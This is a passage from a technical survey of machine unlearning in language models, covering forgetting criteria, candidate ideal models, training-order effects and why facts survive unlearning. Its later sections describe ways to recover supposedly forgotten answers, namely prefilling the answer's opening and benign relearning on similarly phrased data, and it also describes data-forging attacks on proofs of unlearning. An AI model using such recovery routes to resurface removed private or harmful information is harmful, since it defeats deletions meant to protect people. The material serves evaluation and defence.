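So far D has compared answers as strings. If the ideal model always replied "She was born in Riga" and the unlearned model always replied "Riga", their distance would be 1, although the guess is the same. To compare what the answers mean, we need a map from answers to meanings. Hoche and colleagues write it as g_x(y), the meaning class of answer y to question x. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar map, S = g(Y), in a theoretical analysis of what a model's activations retain, but that map depends on the response alone. Unlearning tests need the version that includes the question, because the reply "B" can mean Tartu in one multiple-choice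 item and Riga in the next.

As with semantic entropy, we add up the probabilities of all answers in a class c, which gives qU(c | x) for the unlearned model and qO(c | x) for the ideal one. Adding up can only bring the two models closer. Within a class, an answer that is too likely and another that is too unlikely partly cancel, and the gap between two sums is never larger than the sum of the gaps. Hence

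TV(qU(· | x), qO(· | x)) ≤ TV(pU(· | x), pO(· | x))

If outputs are close, their meanings are close too. The reverse is false, since the two replies about Riga are at distance 1 as strings and 0 as meanings.

For invariance, comparing meanings is more useful than comparing strings. An ideal model answers an English question in English and a German question in German, so the distance d between its two answers can be nearly 1 when they are compared as strings. The bound 2e + d then exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. If "geboren in Riga" and "born in Riga" belong to the same class, d is small and the bound is informative. The derivation is the same, with q in place of p.

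We still have to choose how finely to divide replies into classes. Each city could be a class, with one more for replies that name no city. The coarsest useful map has only two classes, one for answers that give the fact away and one for all others. This map also works for the reverse question, where the revealing answer is "Ilse Marant" rather than "Tartu". With two classes, the distance is the difference between the two models' probabilities of giving the fact away. It does not capture any other difference between their answers, so a model trained to output "Riga" every time is close to the ideal by this measure even if the ideal model outputs "Riga" only a quarter of the time.

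Any automatic version of g will also make mistakes. For example, an entailment test that is too strict would put "Tartu" and "She was born in Tartu" into different classes and undercount the leak.

A common shortcut is to check only a few reference answers chosen in advance, which guarantees neither kind of closeness. TOFU's forget quality compares the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models assign to a fixed paraphrase of the correct answer, relative to some false answers. The score is the logarithm of a p-value, so 0 is best. When Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.1-8B forget 1 per cent of TOFU's authors, the score improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still reproduced original answers word for word. With the original answers as references instead of the paraphrases, the score was −31.05.

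### Two criteria that need no ideal model

The definition is demanding because it presupposes an ideal model. Other definitions look only at the unlearned model, and they are easier to check.

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting with a threshold. Attention determines how much weight a language model gives each earlier token. The paper's method flattens these weights, which blurs specific associations, and trains the model to imitate its own blurred version on the forget set. In the theoretical analysis, the blurred version has forgotten a fact if, given the question and the answer so far, it assigns the token that carries the fact a probability of at most ε_F. The paper sets this small number at roughly the chance of guessing the right name at random from the plausible ones.

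A threshold like this sets only an upper limit, so a probability of zero passes even where the ideal model would sometimes guess correctly. More seriously, the right threshold depends on the prompt. If ε_F is 0.05 and the ideal model gives "Tartu" a probability of 0.30 as the answer to "In which Estonian city was Ilse Marant born?", the ideal model itself would fail. We could set a separate threshold for each prompt, but a sensible choice would be the probability under a model without the fact, so we would need the ideal model again.

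Zare Zade and colleagues require the average of −log p over the factual tokens in the whole forget set to reach a target, but the average can reach it even when a fact has survived. A target of 3.0, for example, corresponds to a probability of about 0.05. If the model gives one fact a probability of 0.001 and another 0.90, the average is (6.9 + 0.1)/2 = 3.5, so the set passes although the second fact is untouched.

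Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, compare the probabilities of the correct answer and a refusal. The correct answer is more likely before unlearning, and the refusal should be more likely afterwards. They also require the log-probability of the answer to each neighbouring fact to change by no more than a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, a neighbouring answer that started with a probability of 0.80 has to stay between about 0.72 and 0.88. Including neighbours in the definition is an advantage over a definition restricted to E(f), which leaves them to a separate condition.

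The comparison with a refusal is weaker. A model that refuses with probability 0.50 and says Tartu with probability 0.45 meets the criterion because it is more likely to refuse than to answer, but a user who asks three times will probably get the answer. A retrained model that never had the fact but guesses freely might say Riga with probability 0.60, Tartu with 0.02 and refuse with 0.01, and it would fail. In the experiments with Llama-3-8B, Dahal and colleagues' method got a perfect forgetting score on direct questions with a refusal rate of zero, so a model can evidently do well on their tests without refusing.

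Both criteria apply only to the prompt in the forget set, though Dahal and colleagues test paraphrases and reverse questions separately. Requiring both criteria for every prompt in E(f) would cover more wordings, but it would not settle what level of probability counts as ignorance.

### The example in numbers

Suppose that a developer has used the direct question about Marant for unlearning and now tests the model on that question, a paraphrase and the German translation. For simplicity, assume that the original model responds the same way to all three, and that the ideal model does too. Each probability is the chance that a model answers Tartu in any form, which corresponds to the map with two classes.

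| Wording | Original model | Ideal model | Unlearned model | Distance from ideal | Residual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained question | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.019 | −0.02 |
| Paraphrase | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| German translation | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

The last column uses a measure from Skow and colleagues:

R = (pU − pO) / (pFT − pO)

pFT is the probability under the original model, which in their experiments was fine-tuned on the facts. The denominator is how much more probable the answer was under the original model than under the ideal one, and the numerator is how much of that excess remains after unlearning. For the paraphrase, R = (0.62 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 0.68. A value of 0 matches the ideal model, 1 means that unlearning left the probability unchanged, and a negative value means that the answer has become less likely than under the ideal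 model. Skow and colleagues use the length-corrected probability of one fixed answer, so they vary the wording of the question but do not add up the probabilities of different wordings of the answer.

On the trained question, the unlearned model meets the threshold of 0.05, and it also passes the comparison with a refusal as long as refusals have a probability above 0.001. But over the three wordings, mean residual access is 0.53 and the worst case is 0.94. The smallest tolerance for which the definition holds is 0.83, far too large to call the fact forgotten. A tester without the ideal model's probabilities could still have found the problem by assuming that the ideal model treats the trained question and the translation alike. The unlearned model's answers to those two differ by 0.849, so its distance from the ideal must be at least 0.42 on one of them.

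The mean depends heavily on which wordings the tester includes. If we add seven near copies of the trained question, each with a residual access of −0.02, the mean drops to 0.15 while the worst case stays at 0.94. Negative values can also distort the mean. They can't fall below −0.023 when the ideal probability is 0.02, but they can fall further when the ideal model often guesses right. When Skow and colleagues unlearned facts in one language by gradient difference and tested them in others, mean removal (1 − R) was 110.5 per cent for questions asked and answered in the same language. The mean can exceed 100 per cent only if some languages have fallen below the ideal, yet the worst language still had 26.2 per cent of its access left.

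Unlike the plain distance, R also becomes unstable when the original model had barely learned the fact. If pFT exceeds pO by only 0.01, a random change of 0.01 in pU changes R by 1.

We now replace the unlearned model with one that answers "I can't help with that" under all three wordings. To score it, we need the rest of the ideal model's distribution. We assume the ideal model says it doesn't know, in various phrasings, with probability 0.60, and answers Riga with probability 0.25, Vilnius with 0.13 and Tartu with 0.02.

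When whole outputs are compared, the refusing model is at distance 1 from the ideal model, because the ideal model never uses that sentence. When outputs are grouped by meaning, the distance depends on the classes chosen. If refusals and admissions of ignorance both count as naming no city, that class has probability 1 for the refusing model and 0.60 for the ideal one, so the distance is 0.40. If the classes only separate answers that reveal Tartu from answers that don't, the distance is 0.02, and the refusing model passes with a tolerance of 0.05.

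The 0.02 figure is enough for a developer who only wants to keep users from learning the birthplace, but one who also wants to hide whose data was removed has to consider the other distances. A distance of 1 means that a single reply is enough to tell the refusing model from one that was never trained on text about Marant. The distance of 0.40 treats "I can't help with that" and "I don't know who she is" as the same answer. If we count declining to answer and not knowing as different meanings, that distance also becomes 1.

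## Which model counts as ideal, and can an unlearning method reach it?

The definition of semantic forgetting assumes an ideal model but doesn't specify which one. Researchers have proposed several, and an unlearned model can be close to one and far from another. Suppose five web pages state that Marant was born in Tartu, and the owner of one page withdraws permission to use it. A model retrained without that page still learns her birthplace from the other four, so an unlearned model that matches it should answer "Tartu". But if Marant asks the developer to remove her birthplace, that answer is a failure, and the ideal model must be one trained on data that never states that fact.

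### Removing a document and removing a fact

Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular training examples, called the forget set, and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept. Untraining aims for a model trained on all the data except the forget set, while unlearning aims for a model trained without any example that conveys the concept. The goals coincide when the forget set already contains every such example, but otherwise they can require very different changes. If four other pages in the data also give Marant's birthplace, one page about her may have had almost no influence of its own. A developer who has to untrain that page can then leave the model as it is, but unlearning her birthplace still requires a large change.

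Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction but use "unlearning" for the opposite side of it. They argue that machine unlearning should refer only to bringing a model close to one retrained without a precisely specified forget set, and that attempts to remove knowledge need other names, such as suppression or editing.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DUSK*, measured how leaving a document out of training affects a model's knowledge of facts found only in that document and facts that other documents also state. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles, such as an interview and a list. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document has twelve more who appear nowhere else. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on all five documents and another without one of them, then scored both models' answers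 from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct answers. Leaving the document out lowered the score from 83.8 to 5.2 on facts found only there, and from 98.6 to 98.3 on facts that the other documents also stated.

None of the nine unlearning methods that Jeung and colleagues tested came close to this pattern. Scores ranged from 24.3 to 55.1 on the document's own facts and from 33.5 to 74.0 on the shared facts. Part of the damage came from the stopping rule, because they ran each method until its score on facts found only in the retained documents fell below 70. But stopping earlier would probably have left even more of the facts that should be removed.

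Removing every text that states a fact requires finding them all, and a search for "Ilse Marant was born in Tartu" would miss a page that calls her a native of the city. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment with a filter that matches exact wording. The researchers collected texts that a model could complete word for word, removed every training sequence that shared a set number of consecutive tokens with any of them, and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed some of the texts verbatim, either because passages with shorter overlaps had stayed in the data or because the texts were easy to predict.

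Inference makes the boundary even less clear. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is France's capital may still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that a forget set smaller than S_full does not determine which concept its examples represent.

The choice of ideal model also decides whether a surviving paraphrase counts as a failure. Triantafillou and colleagues raise this question about paraphrases that stay likely after NPO. If the goal is to match a model retrained without one page, the paraphrases may be acceptable, because the retrained model might produce them too. If the goal is semantic forgetting, they are a failure, so the ideal model must be trained without any text that states the fact.

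### Restoring an earlier model

Sometimes a developer wants unlearning to restore a fact. Suppose later training on a hoax taught the model that Marant was born in Riga. The ideal is then the model as it was before that training, which answers Tartu.

In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of recovery. They started with Llama-3-8B, which correctly answered 65 per cent of questions about 1,051 facts on 50 entities, and trained it on 3,000 generated passages containing false versions of such facts. In the five settings that mixed in unrelated text, accuracy fell to between 44 and 51 per cent. They then used unlearning methods to remove the effect of the same passages. NPO brought accuracy back to between 63 and 65 per cent, whereas gradient ascent lowered it further, to between 33 and 42 per cent.

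In one setting, NPO recovered the correct answer to 73 per cent of the questions that the original model answered correctly and the corrupted model did not. Gradient ascent recovered 21 per cent, and for another 66 per cent it replaced the false answer with a different wrong one. A test that only checked whether the false answer was gone would have scored the two methods similarly, at 94 per cent for NPO and 88 per cent for gradient ascent.

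The setup made recovery easier than it might be in practice. The false facts came last in training. Rezaei and colleagues also confined both the corruption and the unlearning to the same small set of added parameters, so the original ones stayed unchanged. They then tried a broader corruption, putting the names of five of the entities into unrelated encyclopedia passages. Accuracy on those entities fell from 67 to 31 per cent, and the best unlearning method raised it only to 32.

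### A model that declines to answer

A developer could also treat a model that refuses to answer as the ideal. Such a model is easy to build, and for dangerous questions it may be what the developer wants. But it can be far from a retrained model, as the distances for "I can't help with that" showed. Yoon and colleagues count refusal as alignment with a policy, and the developer has to specify which questions the model should refuse under that policy. Retraining determines whether the model can still name the river that flows through Marant's birthplace, but a developer who uses refusals has to decide whether the model should answer that question.

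The four candidates would answer the question about Marant as follows.

| Ideal model | Likely answer to "Where was Ilse Marant born?" | Request that it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without one of the five pages | Tartu | The owner of the page withdraws permission. |
| Retrained without any text that states her birthplace | A guess, or "I don't know" | Marant wants her birthplace removed. |
| The model before training on a hoax about Riga | Tartu | The developer wants to undo false information. |
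| A model that declines | "I can't help with that" | The developer wants to keep the answer from users. |

### Whether the ideal serves the people who ask

In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) argue that the technical methods of unlearning may not match its ethical goals. They distinguish never knowing something (or forgetting it exactly), which corresponds to retraining; forgetting it imperfectly, which corresponds to most unlearning methods; and knowing it but not acting on it, which corresponds to output filters.

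Aslam and colleagues describe Dorian, a fictional man whom anonymous posts falsely accused of fraud. The posts have disappeared from the web, but a language model trained on them repeats the accusation. Dorian presumably wants the accusation completely removed from the model, but an approximate method may leave traces that the right prompt can bring back. A filter would help him even less, because it would leave the accusation in the model and only block it from the output. Aslam and colleagues compare filters to a state that records its citizens' movements and promises never to use the records. The citizens can still object to the state having the records at all.

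They argue that how much Dorian may demand depends on what developers can do. Nobody can reasonably demand that a friend erase a memory exactly, because people can't do that, but developers can retrain a model. Stability AI removed explicit images from the training data for version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but kept the works of artists who had objected to their use. This shows that a company can exclude a whole category of data when it trains a new version, but not that it could afford to retrain for every request.

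Aslam and colleagues treat retraining without the posts as equivalent to never having learned the accusation, but this also holds only if the accusation appears nowhere else in the training data. Dorian's case meets this condition because the accusation never spread beyond the posts. If four other sites had repeated it, a model retrained without the posts would probably still produce it.

Retraining can even harm people who have not requested deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a published median. The median of the ages 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 is 40. If the oldest person withdraws and the new median is the lower of the two middle values, it is 30, which reveals someone else's age.

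Unlearning is also hard to prove because different datasets can produce the same parameters, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. A developer could look for other examples that would have produced almost the same parameter updates as the data to be removed, then claim to have trained on those instead. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the parameters can't prove unlearning, and that a developer has to let outsiders audit the procedure.

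Later work suggests that such forgery is difficult in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that forged updates differ from the real ones by far more than the small errors from repeating the same computation, often several orders of magnitude more. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves an upper bound on the size of the set of data that could be used for forgery.

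The problem of proof matters less for semantic forgetting. Marant needs evidence about a company's procedure to know whether it still uses her page, but she needs to test the model's answers to know whether it still reveals her birthplace. A retrained model can be the standard for those answers even if its parameters don't prove which data produced them.

### Two training histories and one target

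Suppose a developer has chosen the retrained model as the ideal. Yu and colleagues ask whether a fast unlearning method can reach it regardless of the model's training history. They study local methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO are local unless the developer adds a retain term. Developers usually train language models in several stages with different data, and a local method doesn't take the order of the stages into account.

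The proof uses linear regression in place of a language model. The model predicts a number for an input x by multiplying each part of x by a parameter and adding up the results, written x·θ, where θ is the list of parameters. In the case they study, the model has so many parameters that different values of θ can fit the data equally well. Training has two stages, one on dataset A and one on dataset B, and each stage minimises

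‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

where the rows of X are the stage's inputs, y contains the correct outputs, and θ_prev is the list of parameters from the previous stage. The constant μ sets the penalty for moving away from θ_prev. This is a form of ridge regression. Starting from zero, training on A and then B gives the parameters θ_AB, and the reverse order gives θ_BA. For randomly drawn data, the two differ with probability one.

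Now both models unlearn a forget set of k examples, with inputs X_U and outputs y_U, by gradient ascent on the average squared error. With step size η, each step is

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + (2η/k) · X_Uᵀ(X_U θ_{t−1} − y_U)

If we write this step for both models and subtract, y_U cancels. The difference between their parameters, Δ, therefore changes according to

Δ_t = (I + M) Δ_{t−1}, and so Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) · X_UᵀX_U

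Multiplying by the identity matrix I leaves the difference unchanged. Adding M stretches the part of the difference that lies in the span of the forget set, meaning all the directions that combinations of its inputs can produce. The part perpendicular to the span stays the same. Yu and colleagues prove that the part of Δ₀ inside the span, PΔ₀, is nonzero with probability one, so it grows at every step.

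Suppose the forget set has one example with the input (1, 0) and η is 0.05. M then increases the difference in the first parameter by 10 per cent at each step. A difference of 0.01 grows to 0.026 after 10 steps and to 1.17 after 50.

The remaining step is to show that the difference appears in the models' predictions. For m randomly drawn test inputs, with m at least k, the average squared gap between the predictions (the RE distance) satisfies

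RE distance ≥ (σ² ‖PΔ₀‖² / 4m) · (1 + ρ)^(2t)

once t is large enough. The number σ is positive and measures how strongly differences inside the span affect the test predictions. The number ρ, also positive, is the average rate at which M stretches PΔ₀. If both models were within a tolerance e of the same retrained model, the triangle inequality would limit the RE distance between them to 4e. The lower bound grows exponentially and eventually passes 4e, so at least one of the models must then have missed the target.

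Yu and colleagues conclude that, for models trained in stages, an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: it works without knowing the training history, it reaches the retrained model, and it uses only gradients from the forget set. They call this an impossibility triangle.

### Four orders of the same training stages

To test whether language models also depend on the order of training, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and refusals of unsafe requests. The first three always came in the same order, while the refusals came first, second, third or last. The team then used gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO to unlearn the refusals.

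After one pass through the forget set, about 35 steps, the results already differed widely depending on the order of training. In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusal and 20 rewordings of it by 14.9 if the refusals had come first in training, but by only 2.9 if they had come last. The effect on GSM8K accuracy differed by over 20 per cent between orders. In Qwen2.5-14B, the change in accuracy from gradient ascent ranged from a gain of 5.9 percentage points to a loss of 22.5, depending on the order.

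In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when unlearning came directly after training on the refusals. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, gradient ascent in this order even made the refusal and its rewordings more likely on average. On their project page, Yu and colleagues say that it is unfair to compare unlearning methods without considering the order of training.

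The starting probabilities do not fully explain the differences. Some pairs of Llama-3.2-1B versions, and some pairs of Llama-3.1-8B versions, made nearly identical predictions before unlearning and still diverged. Chance is harder to rule out because Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random seeds only for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With four seeds, the confidence intervals were narrow for the first few steps and then widened.

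### How much the result rules out

The exponential bound may take hold only after many steps, when gradient ascent has ruined the model anyway. In the linear case, the error on the forget set grows just as the difference between the models does:

X_U θ_t − y_U = (I + (2η/k) · X_U X_Uᵀ)^t (X_U θ₀ − y_U)

In the numerical example, a model that starts with an error of 0.1 on the forget example has an error of 11.7 after 50 steps, which is ten times the difference between the two models. By then, neither model is close to a sensible retrained model, whatever the order of training. Yu and colleagues reply that stopping early does not solve the problem, because their language models diverged within a few steps at several learning rates.

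The linear case also has a simpler obstacle, which affects every local method from the first step. All gradients on the forget set lie in the span of its inputs, so a local method can't change the part of Δ₀ perpendicular to that span. On test inputs perpendicular to the span, the two models therefore differ by as much as they did before unlearning. If that difference is too large for both models to be within tolerance of the same target, no number of local steps can bring them both within it.

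Both arguments assume that the two models share a target. But a developer would probably retrain in stages too, and if the forget set is only part of dataset A, retraining on the rest of A and then B could give a different target from retraining on B first. The lasting difference outside the span might then be no more than the difference between the two targets. The exponential argument still holds, because the targets stay a fixed distance apart while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing, but it requires more unlearning steps. Yu and colleagues regard the dependence on order as a fault in retrain equivalence itself, which assumes that only the content of the training data matters.

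Their four-order experiments do not have this problem. Removing the refusals from any of the four orders leaves the same three stages in the same sequence, so the models all have the same target, apart from chance variation. The experiments compare unlearned models only with each other, so they suggest that the models can't all be close to that target but don't measure how far each one is from it.

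The result for linear regression has not been proved for language models. Yu and colleagues chose the simpler setting because the theory of deep networks is still undeveloped, and they cite work suggesting that linear models with many parameters share some of the networks' behaviour. Their experiments support the claim that order matters in language models, but not the claim that the gap must grow exponentially. The experiments also concern a habit of refusing, which may not behave like a single fact.

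The theorem's most important practical limit is that it does not cover methods that use retain data, as many do. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, but they doubt that using retain data is an easy solution, since the amount needed typically grows with the complexity of the data. Results from Jeung and colleagues also show that a method can use retain data and still end up far from the retrained model. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retained documents scored 38.2 on the facts it should have removed and 63.7 on the shared ones, compared with 5.2 and 98.3 for the retrained model.

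A developer can also prepare for unlearning before or during training. Thudi and colleagues describe a system that divides the data into separate parts and trains a model on each, so that a removal request requires retraining only one of them. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) uses a stored record of training to delete examples exactly from language models with billions of parameters. But deleting one page about Marant exactly would leave her birthplace in the model if the other four pages remained. The paper also distinguishes exact deletion from behavioural goals.

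The remaining option is to give up retrain equivalence. Semantic forgetting gives up part of it by requiring closeness to the ideal model only on prompts that ask for one fact. The theorem concerns predictions on randomly drawn test inputs, so it does not rule out this narrower goal. But training order can still affect whether forgetting extends to paraphrases, as the experiment with 40 unsafe prompts showed.

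## Why does training against one sentence often leave the fact in place?

Gradient ascent and NPO often make one sentence unlikely while sentences with the same meaning stay likely. Researchers have looked for the cause in the arithmetic of next-token probabilities, the repetitive style of forget sets, and the way the model learned the fact.

### Where the lost probability goes

At each position in a text, a language model computes a score for every token, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, then

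p_i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j)

Let t be the token that unlearning targets. Its log-probability is z_t minus the logarithm of the sum, so the derivatives are

∂ log p_t / ∂z_t = 1 − p_t
∂ log p_t / ∂z_i = −p_i, for every other token i

Unlearning by gradient ascent lowers log p_t, so it moves against these derivatives. If it could adjust the logits directly, a step of size η would lower z_t by η(1 − p_t) and raise every other logit z_i by ηp_i. The logits of the most likely alternatives would therefore rise the most. NPO and SimNPO multiply each answer's step by a weight, which changes the step's size but not its direction.

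Suppose a model continues "Her father worked as a" with "physician" at a probability of 0.7, "doctor" at 0.2 and all other tokens together at 0.1. Unlearning reduces the probability of "physician" to zero. If the other tokens keep their ratios to one another, each of their probabilities is divided by 0.3, and "doctor" rises from 0.2 to 0.67. About two-thirds of the model's continuations would then still reveal the father's occupation.

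In *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that gradient ascent has a general weakness, which they call logit-ratio preservation. Suppressing the target token makes its synonyms more likely. If the target's probability falls from p_t to zero, a synonym's probability rises from p_s to p_s / (1 − p_t), provided that all logits except the target's move by the same amount. They also assume that the second most likely token is a synonym or another highly plausible alternative.

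The derivatives above violate the first assumption because they raise the logit of "doctor" faster than the other tokens' logits. If the remaining 0.1 of probability is spread evenly over ten tokens, five steps of size 1 on the logits lower the probability of "physician" to 0.02 and raise that of "doctor" to 0.94, well above 0.67.

A real model can't adjust its logits one by one, however. Each logit is the product w_i·h of a vector w_i for that token and the activations h in the last layer, so a change in h moves the logits of similar tokens together. A gradient ascent step on h alone changes z_i by

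−η w_i · (w_t − w̄)

where w̄ is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that every vector has length 1, that the product of the vectors for "physician" and "doctor" is 0.8, and that a single unrelated token, with a vector perpendicular to both, has the remaining probability of 0.1. A step of size 1 then lowers the logit of "physician" by 0.14 and that of "doctor" by 0.04, and raises that of the unrelated token by 0.1. The unrelated token gains about twice as much probability as "doctor". Similarity between synonyms can thus work against substitution, and the softmax alone does not determine which effect is stronger.

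The second assumption also fails for many facts. A proper name like Tartu has no obvious synonym. After "Ilse Marant was born in", the second most likely token may be the start of "Riga", so the lost probability goes to a false answer. But the wording can change at an earlier token. If unlearning makes "Ilse" less likely as the first word of the answer, "She" may become more likely and lead to "She was born in Tartu".

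To support their explanation, Zhai and colleagues cite an experiment with their own method, which pushes the logits of the K most likely tokens towards a common value. When they set K to 1, so that the method acted only on the top token, model utility on TOFU fell to about 0.0001. They attribute the drop to probability shifting to synonyms. But model utility measures answers to questions outside the forget set, so the result shows damage to other knowledge and does not show that synonyms of the forgotten answers became likely.

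### The probability seesaw

In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked at which tokens gain probability after unlearning. They applied gradient ascent and NPO, both with a retain term, to Llama-2-7B-chat and Gemma-2-2B. The forget set came from KnowUnDo, a collection of generated questions and answers about private details such as addresses. They compared the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning, and call the pattern they found a probability seesaw.

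How unlearning shifts probability depends on how many likely tokens the original model had. When there were several, Xu and colleagues describe two steps. First, the top token becomes less likely and another likely token takes its place, which can still reveal the private detail. In their example, the original Llama model's second most likely token became the most likely after NPO. If unlearning continues, the other likely tokens lose probability too, and it spreads over random tokens, as it did after gradient ascent. When the original model had only one likely token, as Gemma did, the probability went straight to random tokens.

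Logit-ratio preservation can explain the first step and the case with one candidate. If the target has a probability of 0.99, the other tokens share 0.01. Pushing the target's probability to near zero while keeping the ratios among the other tokens makes each of them about a hundred times more likely. A token that had 0.002 now has about 0.2, and it may have nothing to do with the question. The second step contradicts the formula, because the likely alternatives lose probability even though they are not the target. Shared parameters could explain this, and so could a forget set in which an alternative in one answer is the target in another.

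Xu and colleagues observed trained models rather than deriving their result, so their analysis needs no assumption about ratios. But their example of the first step comes from a model trained with NPO, and their example of the second comes from one trained with gradient ascent. These examples can't establish that one model goes through both steps, or how often the token that takes over has the same meaning as the target.

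### Unlearning the sentence pattern instead of the name

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive parts, so it can become tiny while the probability of the part that states the fact hardly changes. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Ilse Marant was born in" with probability 0.8 and then continues with "Tartu" with probability 0.95. Unlearning cuts the first probability to 0.0001 but the second only to 0.90. The probability of the whole answer drops from 0.76 to 0.00009, a large improvement as measured by the training loss. But a user who types the opening words still gets "Tartu" 90% of the time.

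Most tokens in a forget set are of this harmless kind. Zhai and colleagues found that, on average, between 25.5 and 28.2 per cent of the tokens in the answers of TOFU's forget sets carry sensitive information. Gradient ascent still lowers the probability of every token in every answer.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that unlearning mainly suppresses the sentence pattern that the answers share. They used the version of TOFU in which Llama-2-7B-chat must forget ten of 200 fictitious authors. The target questions give an author's place and date of birth and ask for the full name. A typical answer starts with "The full name of the fictitious author born in", repeats the place and date, and ends with "is" and a name, such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Only the name is the fact to forget. The rest is a template that recurs with small changes from author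 to author, so training against ten such answers suppresses the template ten times but each name only once.

They measured the imbalance by dividing the average loss on template tokens by the average loss on name tokens. This ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the template became unlikely faster than the names did. This correlation fits the idea that the names survive, but it does not by itself show that the model would still produce them.

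Yoon and colleagues tested this by giving the unlearned model the question together with the opening of the answer, up to the word "is", and letting it continue. The model produced the correct name for about 90 per cent of the questions at every stage of unlearning they examined, although it had largely stopped giving the name when asked the question alone. The opening repeats information from the question and contains no part of the name, so the model must still have had the link between the birth details and the name.

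To test the suspected cause, they also reworded the questions in the forget set to break their shared pattern, but kept the original answers. The loss ratio then approached 1, and supplying the opening recovered 30 per cent of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none later. This supports the claim that a uniform forget set makes unlearning act on the template. However, each percentage is based on about ten questions, because the forget set covers only ten authors.

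### What brings the names back

Further training provides similar evidence. Yoon and colleagues took models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB and fine-tuned them briefly on one of two harmless datasets. The first contained other questions about authors the models had been trained to forget, such as their awards or genres, with answers that often included the author's name. The second contained questions about the full names of different authors. The second dataset was closer in wording to the target questions and answers, with a similarity of 0.45 compared with 0.23 for the first, on a measure based on single-character edits where 1 means identical text.

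The dataset about different people restored far more of the forgotten names. In one comparison, it restored 20 per cent of them after 11 training steps and 80 per cent after 23, while the dataset about the forgotten authors restored none, even after 47. Yoon and colleagues also gave the same training to a model that had never seen the forget set. It produced none of the names with either dataset, which rules out the possibility that the first model learned them from the new data.

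In a smaller test, Yoon and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B forget facts about Harry Potter that it had learned in its original training, then asked it ten trivia questions such as "What is Harry Potter's birthday?" Training the model on similar trivia about other stories, including Frodo Baggins's birthday, sometimes raised its score to the original level or higher. Training it on passages about Harry Potter had little effect, although the passages fully or partly answered five of the ten questions.

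These experiments show that similar phrasing restores forgotten answers more effectively than a shared subject does. The reason is less certain. Yoon and colleagues found that the similarly phrased data produced activations and gradients closer to those of the target questions, so training on either would change the parameters in similar directions. But they measured this similarity without varying it independently, so its link to the restored answers is only a correlation.

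Xu and colleagues found another sign that unlearning acts on patterns. They used a visualisation tool to trace the strongest connections inside models as the models answered questions. When they kept only connections above a high threshold, the original model had none left, but the models trained with gradient ascent and NPO still had some, particularly for question patterns such as "How does … background …?" They conclude that these methods make models forget question patterns too strongly. They did not test whether removing those connections would change the answers, so this conclusion is weaker than the one from supplying the template.

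### The order in which a model learned two phrasings

The template explanation concerns the forget set, but the same forget set can affect models differently depending on their training history. Yu and colleagues trained six models on the same three answers to each of 40 unsafe prompts, varying the order between models, and then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the answers. Below, U is the harmful phrasing they unlearned, C is the other harmful phrasing, and R is the refusal.

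| Order of learning | Which harmful phrasings became unlikely |
|---|---|
| R, C, U | Only U |
| C, R, U | Only U |
| U, C, R | U and C |
| U, R, C | U and C |
| R, U, C | Only U |
| C, U, R | Only U |

The results began to diverge after the fifth pass through the forget set, and the difference was clear by the tenth. In both models with deep forgetting, the phrasing to be unlearned (U) had come first in training. Other simple rules fail. For example, it isn't enough for U to come before C, because C survived when the order was R, U, C.

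Yu and colleagues set the order themselves, so the experiment is good evidence that order is a cause and not just a correlate. The rule about U coming first is much less certain because it is based on six models, one for each order. Two of the six orders picked at random would have a 60 per cent chance of sharing an answer in the same position, and a 1 in 15 chance of both beginning with U. Yu and colleagues do not claim such a rule or offer a mechanism, and testing it would require repeated runs.

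The answers in this experiment were also very uniform. Every U began "You can try the following steps to make", followed by the harmful item, and every C began "To make", followed by the item and "you need to". C may therefore have survived in four models partly because of the template effect. Gradient ascent could have suppressed the opening of U while leaving the model able to begin with the opening of C. This is a conjecture, because Yu and colleagues did not test whether supplying the opening of U would bring back the rest of the answer.

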